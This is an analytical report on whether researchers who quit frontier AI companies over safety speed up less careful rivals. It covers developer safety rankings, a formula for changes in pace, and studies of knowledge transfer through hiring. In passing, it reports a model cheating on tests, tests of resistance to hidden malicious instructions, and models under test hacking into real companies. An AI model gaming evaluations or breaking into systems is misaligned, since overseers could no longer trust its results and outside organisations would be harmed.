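# Whether safety-motivated resignations speed up less careful AI developers

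## The question and how to break it into parts

Since at least 2024, researchers have been quitting leading AI companies because they think the work is unsafe. A resignation from an AI company is safety-motivated if the person says they left mainly because of concern about the dangers of its work. For example, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. As Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and urged other researchers to think about whether to carry on.

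People who share Coxon's worries disagree about whether leaving helps. Some think it backfires because researchers who quit take their skills and knowledge to less careful rivals. Others answer that people who quit over safety choose careful employers or leave the field. Both views depend on how likely a move to a less careful rival is and how much it would speed that rival up, so evidence can help assess them once it is clear what to count.

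### The companies and the people who leave them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind clearly qualify, and *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, noted new models from all three in November 2026. The boundary is less clear for other companies. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, covers nine companies. The institute looked for companies that had released the most capable models, or had once done so and were still investing, and it wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Besides the three above, it chose Meta and xAI from the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai from China, and Mistral from France. DeepSeek stayed on the list even though it had no model in the top ten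 when the institute made its selection.

What someone takes with them when they resign depends on their job. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, which mostly determines its general capability. Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Alex Turner did this at Google DeepMind for more than two years before he resigned in July 2026 over the company's deal with the Pentagon, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*. Policy staff deal with governments and draft the company's rules on risk, and many never work on a training run.

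Job titles are only a rough guide to what someone knows. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside researcher. The three dispute the company's account. Still, the suspicion only makes sense if safety researchers can know things that would be valuable to a rival.

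### The two claims

The case against quitting starts from tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and so spreads mainly when people move. A training team learns which plausible changes failed, what a run looks like shortly before it goes wrong, and which shortcuts are safe. Little of this is published, but a rival can get it by recruiting someone who was there. Economists call this learning by hiring. It is one kind of knowledge spillover, in which one firm benefits from another's research without paying its full cost.

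Only a handful of employers can make full use of a pretraining researcher who has just quit, and nearly all of them compete with the company the researcher left. A non-compete agreement, a contract that bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a time, may delay a move where courts enforce it, but it eventually expires. The researcher could then join a rival without anyone acting in bad faith, because people need an income, worries fade, and a rival's recruiter can promise that things are different there. The old employer also loses someone who would have argued for caution from the inside.

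Another part of the argument does not depend on the leaver's next job. If a careful company stops, or even slows, somebody else takes the lead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls this a trap because everyone involved seems to believe the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone, since the lead would pass to whoever worries least.

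The opposing claim rests on who resigns. People who give up well-paid jobs over the dangers of AI have shown what they think of carelessness, so of everyone who leaves a frontier developer, they are the least likely to join a company with weaker precautions. Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. On this view, their know-how either goes unused or moves to a more careful employer, and if the old employer was itself careless, the departure slows it down. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If he is right, a public resignation harms the old employer more than a private one.

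Selection is a good answer to the worry about know-how, but it doesn't address the worry about who holds the lead, because a careful company loses a researcher wherever that person goes next.

### Which developers count as less careful

A less careful developer is a frontier developer that takes weaker precautions than the one it is compared with. Any such ranking is a judgement, and whoever uses one has to state its basis.

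The people closest to the matter disagree about which developers are less careful. According to Coxon, Anthropic's staff work on the theory that no rival will act as responsibly as they will. The Week's *Anthropic*, a round-up of press commentary, cites a journalist who says the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes something similar about OpenAI and the Chinese government. Coxon faulted both companies. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff were racing despite understanding them. Turner told NDTV that OpenAI had been very bad for the world, but that Anthropic should slow down more too.

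Some of this disagreement comes from two meanings of "careful". It can mean taking precautions around a model of a given power, through tests, security and limits on release, or it can mean restraint in building more powerful models at all. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes as an early Anthropic employee who left partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better off. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research, later aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. A company could change its position in this way and still run the best safety tests in the industry. The definition above covers only precautions, because this report is trying to estimate pace, and a ranking that included pace would count it twice.

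A published ranking can then serve as an assumption that readers can inspect and replace. For the July 2026 edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts on AI and governance gave the companies letter grades in each domain, each weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the grades on the American university scale, where an A is worth 4.0. One domain, existential safety, covers preparation for extreme risks from systems that match or exceed human abilities, which is close to what most people who resign over safety say they worry about.

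Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed something narrower in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored companies' written policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Developer | Future of Life Institute: overall grade (score) | Same index: existential safety | Stelling and colleagues: written framework |
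|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | D+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | D+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | D | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | F | 21% |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | none published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | none published |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | none published |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | none published |

Both rankings have the same top two companies. Meta places slightly above Google DeepMind in the second, which Stelling and colleagues attribute to their crediting explicit written commitments, of which Meta had more, while broader assessments also count things like safety research. They warn that a company's practices may be better or worse than its documents suggest. They also graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. A ranking by measured behaviour would differ from both. iAfrica's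 *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker in which one Google model cheated on tests at a rate of 62.8 percent, while other Google models were the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions.

The index has weaknesses, several of which the institute admits. It relies mainly on what companies choose to disclose, cannot verify their claims, and may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture. Four of the nine companies did not answer the survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which ranked last, objected that the method does not suit how it develops models. Mistral releases models for anyone to download and modify. Rankings also change quickly, with Meta rising from sixth to fourth and xAI falling from fourth to seventh between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions.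 The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so it does not cover the disclosures that summer that models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into real companies.

Ranking first does not mean a company is safe, since the best overall grade is a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the finding that the largest companies had weakened their commitments. The top four have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development.

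The index can still serve as an assumption, so long as the calculation names the edition and the company used as the standard of comparison. All eight other companies score as less careful than Anthropic, including OpenAI, while six score as less careful than Google DeepMind. The scores slightly favour using Google DeepMind as the standard, because the widest gap between neighbours in the table (0.69 points) separates it from Meta, and every company below that gap fails on existential safety. People inside Anthropic who argue that rivals would be worse usually have Anthropic in mind as the standard. The choice determines whether a researcher who moves from Anthropic to OpenAI counts as having joined a less careful developer, so the estimate should be run with both standards. It should ignore a gap of 0.01, like the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Companies outside the nine have no grade,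 which matters when people who resign start a new company, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI.

### Moving faster and catching up

Even after developers are ranked by how careful they are, "speeding up less careful developers" can mean two things. They may progress faster than they otherwise would have, or they may gain on the more careful ones.

Suppose a careful company loses a good pretraining researcher, who leaves to teach mathematics. Its rivals learn nothing from this and train the same models on the same dates as before. But the careful company's next model comes out a few days late, so the rivals are a few days closer to the company than they would have been, even though their absolute speed has not changed.

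Which of the two matters depends on what one fears. Relative position can seem decisive because, in the reasoning Zarkesh describes, there is a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead if it is more likely than its competitors to do good. The weak point is whether the company would ever give up some of its lead for safety, since a lead it always protects adds little caution. Zarkesh was disturbed by how high the bar seemed to be for any decision that risked falling behind.

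Someone who agrees with Coxon that no frontier developer is acting responsibly will care about the absolute pace of all of them, including the more careful ones. That person would think the researcher who left to teach mathematics did some good, because one company slowed and none sped up. Someone who wants Anthropic to stay ahead would consider it a small setback. The two could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the resignation backfired, so an estimate needs to report the effect on both the developers' absolute pace and Anthropic's lead.

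### The formula

A convenient unit for a change in a developer's pace is days of progress per year. If the pace rises by five days per year, the developer gets as far in twelve months as it would otherwise have got in twelve months and five days. There is less agreement on how to measure progress itself. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, which is roughly how badly a model predicts text after pretraining. Different measures can give different gaps between the same two companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one composite index of capability and three points behind on another.

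The change in pace of the less careful developers that results from one resignation is

T = S − O + R

The numbers in the examples that follow are invented and only show the arithmetic.

S is the gain from hiring the leaver. For each less careful developer, take the chance p that the leaver joins it and multiply by u, the speed-up that the leaver would bring over the counterfactual hire, meaning the person the company would have employed had the leaver not been available. Then add up the results:

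S = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

A 10 percent chance (p) of joining a company that the leaver would speed up by 20 days a year (u) contributes 2 days. The speed-up is measured against the person the company would otherwise have hired, so u is zero if that person is just as good as the leaver. It can be negative if the leaver persuades colleagues at the new company to do more testing. The evidence for p is the record of where earlier leavers went, with some allowance for the fact that people who quit publicly are easier to trace. Strictly, p should include only the chance added by the resignation, since some of those who quit would have moved to the same rival anyway. The evidence for u has to come from studies of what firms gain when they recruit engineers from competitors, combined with a judgment about which knowledge is still useful in another company's systems.

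O is the time the old employer loses, and it counts toward T only if the old employer is one of the less careful developers. If xAI counts as less careful and falls 3 days behind its plans while it looks for a replacement, O is 3 and T drops by 3. Estimating O requires evidence on how much teams suffer when a member leaves and how fast they recover. To test Wiblin's point, we would also want to know whether public resignations discourage other recruits.

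R is the race response: the extra speed of other developers when a competitor advances. In T, it covers the less careful developers. For example, if one of them hires the person who resigned and releases a model early, and another gains a day by cutting its own testing short to keep up, R is 1. Developers can speed up by imitating a rival's released model, which shows them what is possible, or by spending more money and working longer hours. R can also be negative, if a company relaxes when it sees a rival have a setback. One reason to include R is that some companies that weakened their pledges to pause did so by making them conditional on what competitors do. R is hard to estimate because that would take evidence that one developer changed its spending or release dates because of another's progress, and companies usually make such decisions in private.

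The gain of the less careful developers on the more careful ones is

G = T − C

where C is the change in the more careful developers' own pace. If a careful company loses 4 days a year and nothing else changes, C is −4, T is zero and G is 4. C takes in whatever a careful old employer loses, whatever a careful new employer gains, and the race response of the careful group. It therefore needs the same kinds of evidence as S, O and R, gathered for different companies. T and C are totals over groups, and a total of 5 days may mean that one company gained five or that five gained one each. For the gap between two particular companies, it is cleaner to put one on each side.

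If R is zero, the signs of T and G depend on where the person starts and where they end up. If someone leaves a less careful developer for a more careful one, or for no AI company at all, both T and G are negative, provided that the old employer is worse off without them. If someone moves from a careful developer to a less careful one, and is better there than the next candidate would have been, both are positive. If someone leaves a careful developer and then leaves the field, T is zero and G is positive. Coxon's case fits this last description if Anthropic counts as careful and he stays out of the field.

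## What studies of moving engineers show about knowledge transfer

The hardest number in the formula to estimate is u, how much more a leaver would speed up a rival than the person it would otherwise have hired. No published study appears to have measured this at an AI company. But since the late 1990s, economists and management scholars have tracked engineers who changed employers, mostly in the semiconductor industry, and two recent studies have done something similar for AI workers. These studies of learning by hiring are the best available guide to u. Most are little help in estimating p, the chance that someone joins a given rival, because they start with people who had already moved.

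### How researchers detect a transfer

Researchers can use patents to study whether engineers carry knowledge between companies. An American patent names its inventors and the company that owns it, and it must cite the earlier patents it builds on. If the same engineer appears on one company's patent in 1988 and on another's in 1991, a researcher can infer that she moved, then compare how often her new employer cited her old employer's patents before and after the move. A rise suggests that she brought knowledge with her.

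Corredoira and Rosenkopf (2006), in *Learning from Those Who Left*, concede that patent citations are an imperfect measure of knowledge transfer. A patent officer may have added a citation to work the inventors had never seen, and knowledge can pass between firms without producing a patent. Corredoira and Rosenkopf argue that the officers' citations only add noise, because officers have no reason to add more of them after an engineer moves.

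Other researchers look for knowledge transfer in sales data. They start with a production function, an equation that relates a firm's output to its capital, materials and labour, and add a measure of the firms it recruits from. If two companies use the same inputs but the one that recruits from technically advanced employers sells more, its recruits may have brought useful knowledge.

It is hard to tell how much a company's success depends on knowledge its new hires bring, because good firms hire from good firms. A company with money, sound management and interesting problems attracts people from the best laboratories, but it would probably have outsold its competitors even if those people had brought no useful knowledge with them. Patent studies have the same problem. A chipmaker entering a new field will recruit engineers from that field and cite its leading patents, many of which it would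 have cited without the new hires.

The engineers who move aren't a random sample either. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of inventors at IBM, identifies the quality of their work as one driver of their moves. So the engineers whom rivals hire away probably have more valuable knowledge than the colleagues who stay. Choosing at random who moves would remove this selection. A laboratory experiment in a doctoral dissertation, *Knowledge Transfer by Employees Across Firm Boundaries*, does this with groups of volunteers, but nobody can do it with the staff of real companies. Field studies have to find a comparison instead, and the reliability of their results depends on how good that comparison is.

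### What recruits bring with them

Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, examined where later patents that cited important semiconductor patents came from. They found that knowledge tended to stay local in certain regions, especially Silicon Valley. They also traced the job moves of major patent holders and found that engineers who changed firms influenced how knowledge spread within a region. Because anyone can read a published patent, this is evidence that engineers carry tacit knowledge that patents leave out.

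Comparing regions gives weak evidence about the effect of one engineer's move, because Silicon Valley differed from other places in many ways besides job-hopping. Engineers there also swapped information at professional associations and in casual gathering places. The kind of knowledge matters too. Almeida's doctoral thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, combined patent citations with interviews and found that knowledge about designing chips spread locally but knowledge about fabricating them did not.

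It is more useful for estimating u to know when a hire leads to a transfer. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied engineers who left American firms for firms elsewhere, and asked what made the new employer more likely to build on the old one's patents. Transfer was more likely when the hiring firm was less tied to the direction of its own earlier work (less path dependent), when the engineer's expertise was distant from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core technology. Moves across borders seemed to transfer knowledge about as well as moves within a country.

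Pretraining is a core technology for every frontier developer, and a developer that has trained several large models has its own established practices. These results suggest that a pretraining researcher who moves between two leading companies should transfer less knowledge than one who joins a company new to large-scale training. However, citations are biased toward the same result, because they capture a firm's first use of an unfamiliar idea better than a small improvement to something it already does. Much of what a pretraining researcher knows may consist of small improvements.

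Several of the less careful developers in the Future of Life Institute's index are behind the leaders, so it matters what followers learn from the people they hire. In a companion paper on the Korean and Taiwanese semiconductor industries, which were catching up at the time, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003) found that engineers who moved there from the United States built on their former employers' knowledge. This is the historical case that most resembles the worry about quitting, since the engineers carried know-how from leaders to followers. But the firms chose engineers who could help them catch up, whereas a researcher who resigns over safety leaves for reasons unrelated to a rival's needs.

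Singh and Agrawal (2011), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, dealt with selection more carefully than the earlier patent studies. They counted how often the hiring firm cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after the inventor moved there, and did the same for matched patents by inventors who had not been recruited. This comparison accounts for firms that were simply moving into the field, since their citations to both sets should have risen together. Citations to the recruit's earlier patents rose by about 219 percent relative to the matched patents.

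The increase is from a small base, because any one company seldom cites any one outside patent. Singh and Agrawal also found that almost half of it came from the recruits themselves, who kept using their own earlier ideas at the new company. They had expected this share to shrink quickly as colleagues picked up what the recruit knew, but it persisted.

So a good part of what looks like a company learning from a recruit is the recruit continuing their earlier work. This hardly matters to a rival that wants someone to do the same job, since the work gets done either way, but it matters a lot when the job changes. Suppose a pretraining researcher resigns over safety and joins a rival's alignment team. She no longer applies her old ideas to training runs, which removes roughly half of the effect if AI resembles the industries in the patent data. Her new colleagues in pretraining might still learn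 from her in conversation.

### Knowledge that flows back

An engineer's move also connects the two companies, and knowledge can pass either way. Corredoira and Rosenkopf saw that this could help separate two explanations of learning by hiring. Only the new employer should gain if the knowledge is a skill the recruit brings, but the old employer should learn something too if knowledge passes through friendships between the recruit and former colleagues.

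One study examined about 42,000 patents from 154 firms that held American semiconductor patents. For every pair of firms and each year from 1985 to 1995, it counted how often the first firm cited the second. The count was higher after an inventor had left the first firm for the second, even after the study accounted for other links between the firms, such as alliances. The effect was stronger when the two firms were far apart. Nearby firms already have plenty of ways to learn about each other's work, so one more contact adds little, while a former colleague on another continent may be the only contact there.

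The same authors suggest two mechanisms. Former colleagues may keep talking, and an executive at National Semiconductor described an industry in which "everybody knows everybody" because everyone had once worked together. Alternatively, the departure may draw the old employer's attention to a company it had overlooked, particularly a young one. The old employer could then learn from published patents it had not read.

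Corredoira and Rosenkopf conclude that their results cast doubt on the belief that losing employees means losing knowledge, which goes further than their evidence. A company can cite its competitor more often and still be worse off for having lost the engineer. Selection is also a problem, because two firms whose research is converging will exchange more staff and cite each other more, even if neither trend causes the other. The 2006 paper is also a preliminary version of an article they published in 2010.

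The estimate should still count the reverse flow as a reduction in the old employer's loss. In an invented example, a careful company loses 4 days a year when a researcher joins a less careful rival, and the rival gains 10, so C is −4, T is 10 and G is 14. If the careful company then learns enough from the rival to recover one day, C rises to −3 and G falls to 13, while T stays at 10.

Whether knowledge flows back to the former employer depends on how the person left. The engineers in the patent data mostly changed jobs on ordinary terms and could stay in touch with former colleagues. A researcher who has publicly accused the company of recklessness may find that fewer of them will talk, and someone who leaves the industry, for example to teach, has no rival's secrets to pass on.

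### What firms gain from hiring AI workers

Semiconductor engineers in the 1980s worked on very different problems from AI researchers today. Wang, Feng and Sun (2025) studied AI workers directly in *AI Spillover is Different*. They used about 460 million job records for 2010 to 2023 from Revelio Labs, which compiles employment histories. They counted anyone whose job title or description contained a term such as "machine learning" or "neural network" as an AI worker, which gave them about 1.2 million people, or roughly 0.2 percent of the total.

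The researchers then identified where 3,502 listed American companies had hired their AI workers from over the previous five years. They calculated each company's "AI pool", the average share of AI workers at the firms it had recruited them from, weighted by the number of AI recruits from each. If half of a company's AI recruits came from a firm where 10 percent of the staff worked on AI, and half from one where 2 percent did, its pool is 6 percent.

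Wang and colleagues added the pool to a production function for sales and estimated a coefficient of 0.005. Because sales and the pool are both in logarithms, this means that a 1 percent larger pool is associated with 0.005 percent higher sales, and a doubled pool with about 0.35 percent higher sales. They describe the result as a contribution to productivity of around 0.5 percent.

Wang and colleagues compare their result with earlier work on IT workers in general, where the usual estimate is 2 to 3 percent. Much of that work follows Tambe and Hitt's *Job Hopping, Information Technology Spillovers, and Productivity Growth* (2014), which showed how to measure spillovers through a network of job moves. According to Wang and colleagues, Tambe and Hitt found that firms that hired experienced IT workers from IT-intensive employers gained the equivalent of 20 to 30 percent of what those employers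 earned on their own IT investment.

On these figures, AI recruits contribute less in total than IT recruits. But IT workers are about 2 percent of the workforce, ten times the share of AI workers, so AI recruits contribute more relative to the size of their group. The first two rows of the table make this adjustment to the published comparison. The last two apply it to another regression, in which Wang and colleagues included both AI hiring and other IT hiring in case the AI pool partly reflected the benefits of hiring good programmers.

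| Group of recruits | Elasticity of sales | Share of workforce | Elasticity per percentage point of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI workers, alone | 0.005 | 0.2% | 0.025 |
| IT workers, earlier studies | 0.02 to 0.03 | 2% | 0.010 to 0.015 |
| AI workers, with other IT hiring included | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.010 |
| Other IT workers, same regression | 0.005 | about 2% (assumed) | 0.0025 |

In the published comparison, AI workers are between 1.7 and 2.5 times as important as IT workers relative to their number, slightly below the two to three times stated in the abstract. The ratio is about four in the joint regression, but it could easily be three or five because the coefficients have only one significant digit. More than half of the original AI effect disappears in that regression, which suggests that this part came from IT hiring generally. In both comparisons, AI recruits still have a smaller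 total effect than IT recruits but a larger one relative to their number.

The coefficient in the last column describes the benefit of recruiting from more AI-intensive firms. The AI pool is an average over the firms that a company hires from, so a company with one AI recruit from a given firm has the same pool as a company with a hundred. The coefficient therefore gives no direct information about what one more person adds, which is the quantity needed for u.

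Selection is also a serious concern. Wang and colleagues compared companies with others in the same industry rather than with themselves over time, because a company's sources of recruits change too little for the latter to work well. If some companies are permanently better run, sell more and also attract people from AI-intensive employers, the coefficient will be positive even if no knowledge moves. Only about one in seven yearly observations had any AI pool, so the estimate largely reflects differences between companies that had hired AI workers and companies that hadn't.

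#### The two instruments

The researchers used instrumental variables to better isolate the effect of hiring on sales. An instrument is something that changes whom a company hires but affects its sales in no other way. If sales change with the instrument, hiring must be the reason.

The researchers' first instrument uses non-compete agreements, which American states enforce to very different degrees and California bans. For each company, they averaged the strictness of enforcement across the states its AI recruits came from. They reasoned that a change in one state's law alters who is free to leave a job there, and that a company hiring from another state has no influence over that law. The second instrument measures the AI pools of a firm's peers, meaning the companies from which it recruits. Firms that share staff tend to hire alike, so the peers' hiring should predict the firm's own. The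 researchers assumed that the peers' hiring has no separate effect on the firm's sales.

The estimates rose to 0.007 with the first instrument and 0.008 with the second. Wang and colleagues sensibly rely only on both being positive.

Neither instrument is fully convincing. The non-compete measure depends on the states a company chose to recruit from, and a company that can attract people from California may well differ from one that can't. The researchers ran a check that left out companies based in California, but it still included companies elsewhere that hire Californians. Also, among companies that had hired AI workers, sales were higher when the states they recruited from enforced non-competes more strictly. If enforcement worked by blocking useful hires, one would expect sales to be lower.

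The weakness of the peer measure is that companies that exchange staff are often in the same booming business. Wang and colleagues tested for this by looking at companies with no AI pool, whose sales shouldn't move with the instrument, and found no statistically significant relationship. But this is weak reassurance, because the estimate for those companies was 0.277, against 0.039 for the companies that did hire, and it missed significance only because it was so imprecise.

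#### Flat organisations

The paper takes its title from its finding that the benefit of hiring depends on which kinds of firms the recruits come from. Wang and colleagues added a measure of how flat the source firms were (how few layers of management they had for their size). It predicted higher sales, with an elasticity of 0.007, and the ordinary AI pool no longer did. A similar measure of how much the source firms relied on prototypes and quick experiments also predicted higher sales, but not once flatness was included. They conclude that hiring from AI-intensive firms that are neither flat nor experimental brings little benefit.

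The proposed explanation is that people in flatter firms do a wider range of work. An engineer who has handled the data, the model and customer complaints can adapt to a new company more easily than one who tuned a single component. Consistent with this, recruits from flatter firms had held more job titles at once and got larger pay rises when they moved, and their new employers obtained patents faster.

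Wang and colleagues' measure of flatness is too doubtful to show that alumni of frontier developers are unusually valuable to rivals, even though these developers experiment constantly and some have few layers of management. They define flatness as a firm's number of employees divided by its number of management levels, out of a possible twelve. Since the number of levels can only vary between one and twelve while the number of employees varies between a few and more than a million, this is mostly a measure of size. In their summary statistics, however, the variable runs from 0 to 12, as a simple count of levels would, whereas employees per level at a company such as Amazon would run into the thousands. Unless they rescaled the variable, a high value could mean that the source firm was more hierarchical, in which case the finding would be reversed.

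### Where AI workers go

The case against quitting assumes that a few companies absorb most of the talent. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, tested something close to this with a larger version of the same database, covering about 535 million employment records. They mapped moves between listed companies within the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia for each year from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as an AI move if the person left an AI job.

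Among companies that received any AI workers, the top tenth took 55.8 percent of them in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. AI hiring was still less concentrated than other hiring, where the top tenth's share stayed near 83 percent throughout. In the United States, new AI hires rose slightly more than proportionally with past ones. A company with twice as many past AI hires as another could expect about 2.07 times as many new ones, while the figure for other workers was about 1.95.

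Despite this concentration, the top companies for AI workers changed more from year to year than those for other workers. Li and colleagues ranked companies by PageRank, which is high for a company that attracts people from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core. In the United States, 72.6 percent of the AI core was still there a year later, compared with 90.5 percent of the core for other workers. In Europe the figures were 66.9 and 91.0 percent, and in Southeast Asia 32.0 and 79.8 percent. Companies outside the core also entered it about three times as often for AI workers as for other workers.

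This makes last year's ranking of recruiters an unreliable basis for estimating p. A less careful developer with few experienced researchers today could be a leading destination in two years. Concentration also affects u, because it changes whom a company would otherwise have hired. A company that already attracts a large share of the field probably has a second candidate nearly as good as the first, so any one leaver adds little. An ambitious company with few applicants would gain more from the same person.

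Li and colleagues also tested whether a central position in these flows goes with a higher enterprise value, roughly the cost of buying a company, including its debts but net of its cash. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they compared each company with itself over time. A rise of one standard deviation in a company's centrality score went with an enterprise value about 2.3 percent higher the following year, after controlling for its AI workforce, other staff, assets and cash. In the same equation, a larger AI workforce went with a slightly lower value, so employing more AI people does not explain the result.

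They then picked 139 companies that had jumped sharply up the ranking between 2013 and 2019, and matched each with a similar company that hadn't. The two groups' values had moved together before the jump. Afterwards, the companies that jumped were worth about 10 percent more than their matches. Their revenue also grew, but the evidence for higher profits was inconclusive.

This is better than simply comparing companies that hire with companies that don't, but it doesn't rule out an obvious alternative explanation. A company with a promising new product attracts engineers and investors at the same time. Matching companies on their past doesn't account for good news that arrives in the year of the jump, and Li and colleagues accept that better prospects could explain both the hiring and the rise in value. Investors may also be reacting to the hiring itself, in which case the rise in value reflects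 what they expect from the recruits rather than what the recruits have done.

### From engineers to frontier researchers

None of these outcomes measures days of progress. A company's sales depend on its products, prices and customers as well as its technology, and a better training method may not produce a patent. If sales were used as a proxy for pace, doubling the AI pool would correspond to 1.3 days of progress a year, or half a day if the equation includes other IT hiring. These figures can't be used to set a value for u, because they describe a change in where a company recruits all its AI staff and come mostly from companies that do not develop frontier models.

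The samples also leave out most of the relevant companies. Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Google DeepMind, as part of Alphabet, and Meta could appear in Li and colleagues' data, because the rest were privately held or based in China. Wang and colleagues could observe people who left a private company such as OpenAI, but could not measure what OpenAI gained by hiring. They counted anyone who mentioned a chatbot or a common statistics library in a job description as an AI worker, and very few of those people have trained a frontier model.

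The data also leave out the most recent years. Li and colleagues' data end in 2022 and, as they point out, largely predate the widespread use of generative AI. Wang and colleagues' data run one year longer, and their year-by-year estimates increase after 2021, so an average over the whole period may understate the recent effect.

Some evidence suggests that a few individuals are worth far more than the average engineer in these studies. Wang and colleagues cite reports that Meta offered leading AI researchers packages of $200 million to $500 million in 2025. A company is unlikely to pay that much for someone it could easily replace, though part of the money may be for keeping the person away from a competitor. Wang and colleagues also note that Meta laid off more than 600 people from its AI division that October, to show that hiring stars does not by itself make an organisation capable. The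 offers are evidence only of what Meta expected from the few people who received them.

There is also a reason to adjust the estimates downward. The patent studies compare a recruit's effect with what the company would have done without that recruit's ideas, but anyone it hired instead would have brought ideas too. If a less careful developer can choose between two experienced researchers from different leading companies, hiring either could triple its use of that person's past work, and u could still be close to zero. The studies' figures are therefore best treated as gross gains, before subtracting what the alternative hire would have contributed.

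None of the studies recorded why people moved, so they can't show whether those who left on principle differ from other movers. The movers were mostly people whom another company wanted and who wanted to go. Someone who resigned over safety and later joined a less careful developer might refuse to work on capabilities or hold back what they know. They might equally have changed their mind and work as hard as anyone. In the first two cases, u would be lower than the studies suggest for an engineer of the same skill, and in the third it would be the same. A reasonable starting assumption is that u is positive for a researcher who does the same work at a company that is behind, and that it is smaller when the job is further from training models or the new employer is closer to the frontier.

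## Which of a researcher's knowledge a rival AI company can use

The studies of engineers do not distinguish between the kinds of knowledge a recruit brings. For a particular researcher who leaves, it is better to distinguish them, because some knowledge is useful at any company for years, while some is useless elsewhere or goes out of date within months.

General skill is the ability to do good research on any company's systems, for example by designing a fair experiment, spotting a suspicious result or picking the one idea in ten that is worth expensive computing time. Unpublished methods are effective techniques that the company keeps secret, such as the proportions in which it mixes its training data. Researchers who leave also remember failed experiments, the plausible ideas that the company tried and dropped. Finally, some of their knowledge is specific to the company's code and hardware,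 such as how to restart a crashed training run with its in-house tools.

### Putting a number on one leaver

For each kind of knowledge, the estimate needs three numbers:

- v is how many days of progress a year the rival would gain if it could use all of this knowledge and had no other source for it.
- t is the share of the knowledge that still works on the rival's systems.
- f is the share of the leaver's first year at the rival for which the knowledge remains an advantage, before the rival learns it some other way or stops needing it.

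Multiply the three, add up the results for all four kinds, and subtract h, which is the same total for the counterfactual hire:

u = (v₁ × t₁ × f₁ + v₂ × t₂ × f₂ + …) − h

In this invented example, a pretraining researcher starts at a rival the week after resigning.

| Kind of knowledge | v (days) | t | f | Contribution (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General skill | 12 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Unpublished methods | 12 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
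| Failed experiments | 8 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Company's own code and hardware | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The total is 19 days. If the rival's next-best candidate would have brought 14 days, u is 5 days. General skill makes up most of the 19 days but adds little to u, because the other candidate is skilled too. If the next-best candidate were a promising graduate worth 6 days, u would be 13 days.

If the same researcher spends a year travelling before joining the rival, the unpublished methods and the knowledge of the old code will be worth nothing, and the failed experiments will be worth 1 day instead of 3. The total falls to 13 days, so the rival would do slightly better to hire the other candidate.

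The values of v should depend on the job the leaver takes, so they should be lower for a pretraining researcher who joins a rival's safety team.

### What travels and how fast it ages

Researchers who move to a rival take almost all of their general skill with them, and it lasts for years. It is also the kind of knowledge that the rival can most easily get from someone else, unless the rival has trouble attracting good people.

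An unpublished method can be short enough to explain in a conversation, so a researcher who leaves can pass it on without taking any files. How well it works at a rival depends on how similar the two companies' models are, since a setting that helps one model may do nothing for a model with a different design. Methods lose their value within months or a few years, as others discover them or find better ones.

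A recruit who knows which ideas failed can save a rival the computing time it would have spent testing them. Companies rarely publish their failures, so a rival has few other ways to learn about them. But an idea may have failed because of a bug, or because the model was too small for it to help, and a recruit who remembers only that it failed could talk the new employer out of something that would have worked. This risk grows as models get larger and the old experiments resemble current practice less.

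Knowledge of a company's own systems is the hardest for a rival to use. Wang and colleagues argue that AI know-how in general is hard to transfer, because AI systems depend more than older business software on a company's data, users and ways of working. They say the older software came with manuals, standard procedures and vendor training, so a worker could apply the same knowledge anywhere. They cite engineers at Netflix, who credit their success partly to knowing well how people use that platform.

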